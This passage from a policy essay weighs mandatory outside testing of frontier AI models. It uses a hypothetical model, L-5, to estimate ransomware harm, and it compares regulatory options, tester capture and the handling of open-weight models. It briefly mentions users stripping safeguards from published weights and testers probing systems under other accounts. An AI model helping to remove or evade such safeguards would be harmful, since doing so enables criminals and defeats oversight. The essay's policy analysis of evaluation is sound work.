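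Exempting small models is a problem because they can be dangerous too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this reason for vetoing an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, saying that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A size threshold can cover very few models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the state laws' computing threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more above the EU's. A regulator could reduce the problem by applying the rules to any smaller model that showed a dangerous ability, as the EU's AI Office already can.

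Hatheway responds to the worry that mandatory tests would slow innovation by citing a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 54% of respondents worldwide were wary of AI. If tests built trust, they might speed up adoption. That is possible, but the survey shows only that people are wary, and AI has spread quickly anyway.

A government can apply its rules to every system sold in its market, including foreign ones, so its own companies need not be at a disadvantage at home. They could still lose sales abroad to rivals that released earlier. And if a foreign system is more dangerous, criminals can use it from anywhere. A twelve-week trial would still be too long for Krishna's few weeks. Regulators could make the delay less harmful by giving a few trusted users the system first, as Sexton proposes for the defenders of critical infrastructure. Those defenders would have time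 to fix their weaknesses while testing continued.

#### Tests that go out of date

Laws take years to change, and developers release several generations of models in that time. If a statute named particular benchmarks, they would soon measure something trivial, and developers would have trained their systems to pass them.

A law can avoid this problem fairly easily by fixing the duty, the timing and the form of the verdict, and leaving the scenarios to evaluators who revise them constantly. Some commercial schemes already do something similar. Desai describes a certificate for AI agents, offered with an American accountants' association, that includes retesting every quarter. But developers can't prepare for a standard that keeps changing, and Carvao thinks evaluation before release becomes risky without clear standards, timelines and rights of appeal. The compromise suggested earlier, publishing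 the scoring rules but keeping the tasks secret, would help here too.

#### Capture of the tester

Testers may come to serve the companies they test. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries about even ordinary contact, such as Friday drinks with the staff. Under the first FRONTIER Act, companies would have paid the private verifiers who audited them, and Sexton warns that these verifiers could become rubber stamps.

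There are good proposals for funding the tests. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared industry fund, and a clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would handle both accreditation and funding. Neither would stop testers from becoming friends with the company's staff or hoping for a job there.

If the law required testing, testers would no longer depend on an invitation, so a developer couldn't punish an unwelcome finding by shutting the tester out of its next model. But a tester that served the developer's interests would do more damage under a mandate. An overly lenient tester misleads its readers even when testing is voluntary, but when testing is official, the company may also have a certificate to show a court.

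#### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Industry's proposals for outside testing mostly concern catastrophic risk, and the Center for Democracy & Technology fears that they may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Hatheway similarly wants tests to cover privacy and the accuracy of information as well as national security. One defence of the narrow focus is that other laws already deal with discrimination and fraud, whose victims can complain and sue, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. With few testers available, it makes some sense to have them test for harms that must not happen even once.

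Scenario testing works best on frequent, countable harms like ransomware attacks. A mandate limited to catastrophes would apply the method where its estimates are weakest and give regulators little practice at checking estimates against events. Including a few everyday harms would let regulators find out whether the method works.

#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download it, run it privately and train it further. A user can then remove the safeguards, and a test that relied on them stops meaning anything. Suppose Larkfield published L-5's weights. All 2,000 attempted attacks a year could then have the system's full help, and on the tester's central figures the added damage would be:

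2,000 × (5% − 1%) × $2 million = $160 million

With the safeguards working as tested, it was $24 million.

The tester should test an open-weight system without safeguards and try modifying it as a criminal might. The audits in the 2024 survey would have included this kind of access. Even so, people may later find better modifications than the tester did, and no regulator can recall copies from private computers. That makes a test before publication more valuable for these systems. It also means a strict rule would keep some of them from being published, a loss to researchers and small companies that rely on them. A national law can also do very little about a model whose weights are published abroad.

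### When a mandate would do more good than harm

The Center for Democracy & Technology is sympathetic to outside testing but wary of the rush to require it. Its article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists eight factors it considers necessary for such assessment to be effective. The center warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

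A testing requirement that covers only compliance would have missed the problem with L-4. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* lists four things that assessors should check: whether the developer follows its framework, whether its measurements of the system's abilities are accurate, whether the safeguards hold up under attack, and whether the framework itself is adequate. This scope is much better, but it still leaves out the last step of a scenario test, which is to estimate the harm. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether a safeguard that fails 15% of the time is good enough.

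The scope also determines who benefits. The Center for Democracy & Technology thinks New York City's law on hiring software was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The catastrophe thresholds in the state laws similarly leave out the firms that L-5 harms.

The danger that mandatory tests will protect companies is greatest if passing brings legal benefits. Before L-5 was released, the tester's verdict on it was "undecidable". If a law shielded developers from lawsuits unless a test had contradicted their claims, a firm that lost $2 million to criminals using L-5 could not sue Larkfield. Such a law might well be worse than no law. A safer rule would let a court consider the test as one piece of evidence.

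Miranda Bogen, who wrote the article with two colleagues, also said in September that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). When evaluators find a problem, those tools could include a deadline for fixing it, a fine, liability or an order to stop the release.

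### Five ways to arrange it

Governments have several options short of a test that can stop a release. The table sets them against the objections above.

| Option | Objections it largely avoids | Objections it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Delay imposed by law; costs forced on small firms; a fixed official test | Capture; too few testers; neglect of everyday harms; altered open-weight models |
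| Disclosure with liability | Too few testers; delay before release; capture of testers | False assurance from the developer's own figures; altered open-weight models |
| Compulsory insurance | A fixed official test; neglect of everyday harms | Immature methods; too few testers; costs for small firms; altered open-weight models |
| Duty to test, no power to block | Most of the delay | False assurance; too few testers; capture; altered open-weight models |
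| Duty to test, with power to block | None of the seven | All seven, with more at stake in each mistake |

Voluntary testing costs least and has produced most of what the public now knows, but the developers who agree to it can set the terms. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers and that many company policies discouraged them. Governments could improve voluntary testing by adopting the legal safe harbour they propose for research done in good faith. This would let the L-5 tester open accounts under other names without fear of being sued, and it would require no licensing office and no delay, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a version of L-5 without safeguards.

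Voluntary tests can also be secret, and customers can't judge how much to trust a test whose rules they haven't seen. In a September letter to President Trump, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the government to release its voluntary framework for reviewing models.

**Disclosure with liability** would make a developer publish its estimate and pay if it caused harm through carelessness. Nobody would have to wait for a tester, and everyday harms would count as much as spectacular ones. But liability works badly for both small and catastrophic harms. A small firm hit by ransomware would struggle to prove that the criminals used L-5 rather than a rival's system. And no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no further caution once the possible damages exceed what the company owns.

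**Compulsory insurance** against all the damage L-5 adds would cost Larkfield at least the expected $24 million a year. Larkfield could save about $16 million of that by cutting the safeguards' failure rate from 15% to 5%. Insurers would also have a reason to keep their tests up to date. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, and an insurance market will become possible only after independent verification exists. Insurance is therefore more a use for test results than a substitute for them. Insurers also could not cover the worst disasters.

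**A duty to test without a power to block release** would give the public an outside estimate for every covered system, including those whose developers would never have volunteered. Testing could continue after release, so it need not delay a launch. Hatheway objects that reviewing a model without consequence isn't meaningful oversight, and developers' patchy public response to past findings supports this objection. But a published result has some consequences, because customers and insurers can read it and it could be evidence under California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Those consequences may be enough for harms that build up slowly, such as ransomware losses, because there is time to correct a mistake.

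**A duty to test with a power to block** is the only one of the five options that can reliably keep a dangerous system off the market, which is a very large advantage when the harm would be irreversible. It also makes each weakness of the tests matter more. If a test wrongly fails a system, people lose a useful product, and officials who dislike a company have a lawful way to hurt it. L-5's range was $10 million to $50 million and the limit was $20 million, so a regulator could have justified either decision.

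Safeguards against abuse are therefore a large part of the design. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Carvao adds statutory limits and protection from political interference. A government could also reserve the power to block models for a few irreversible harms, and require only testing and publication for the rest. It would still have to decide what to do when a test for a possible catastrophe gives an undecidable result. Waiting for better evidence would then mean holding back a system that may be harmless.
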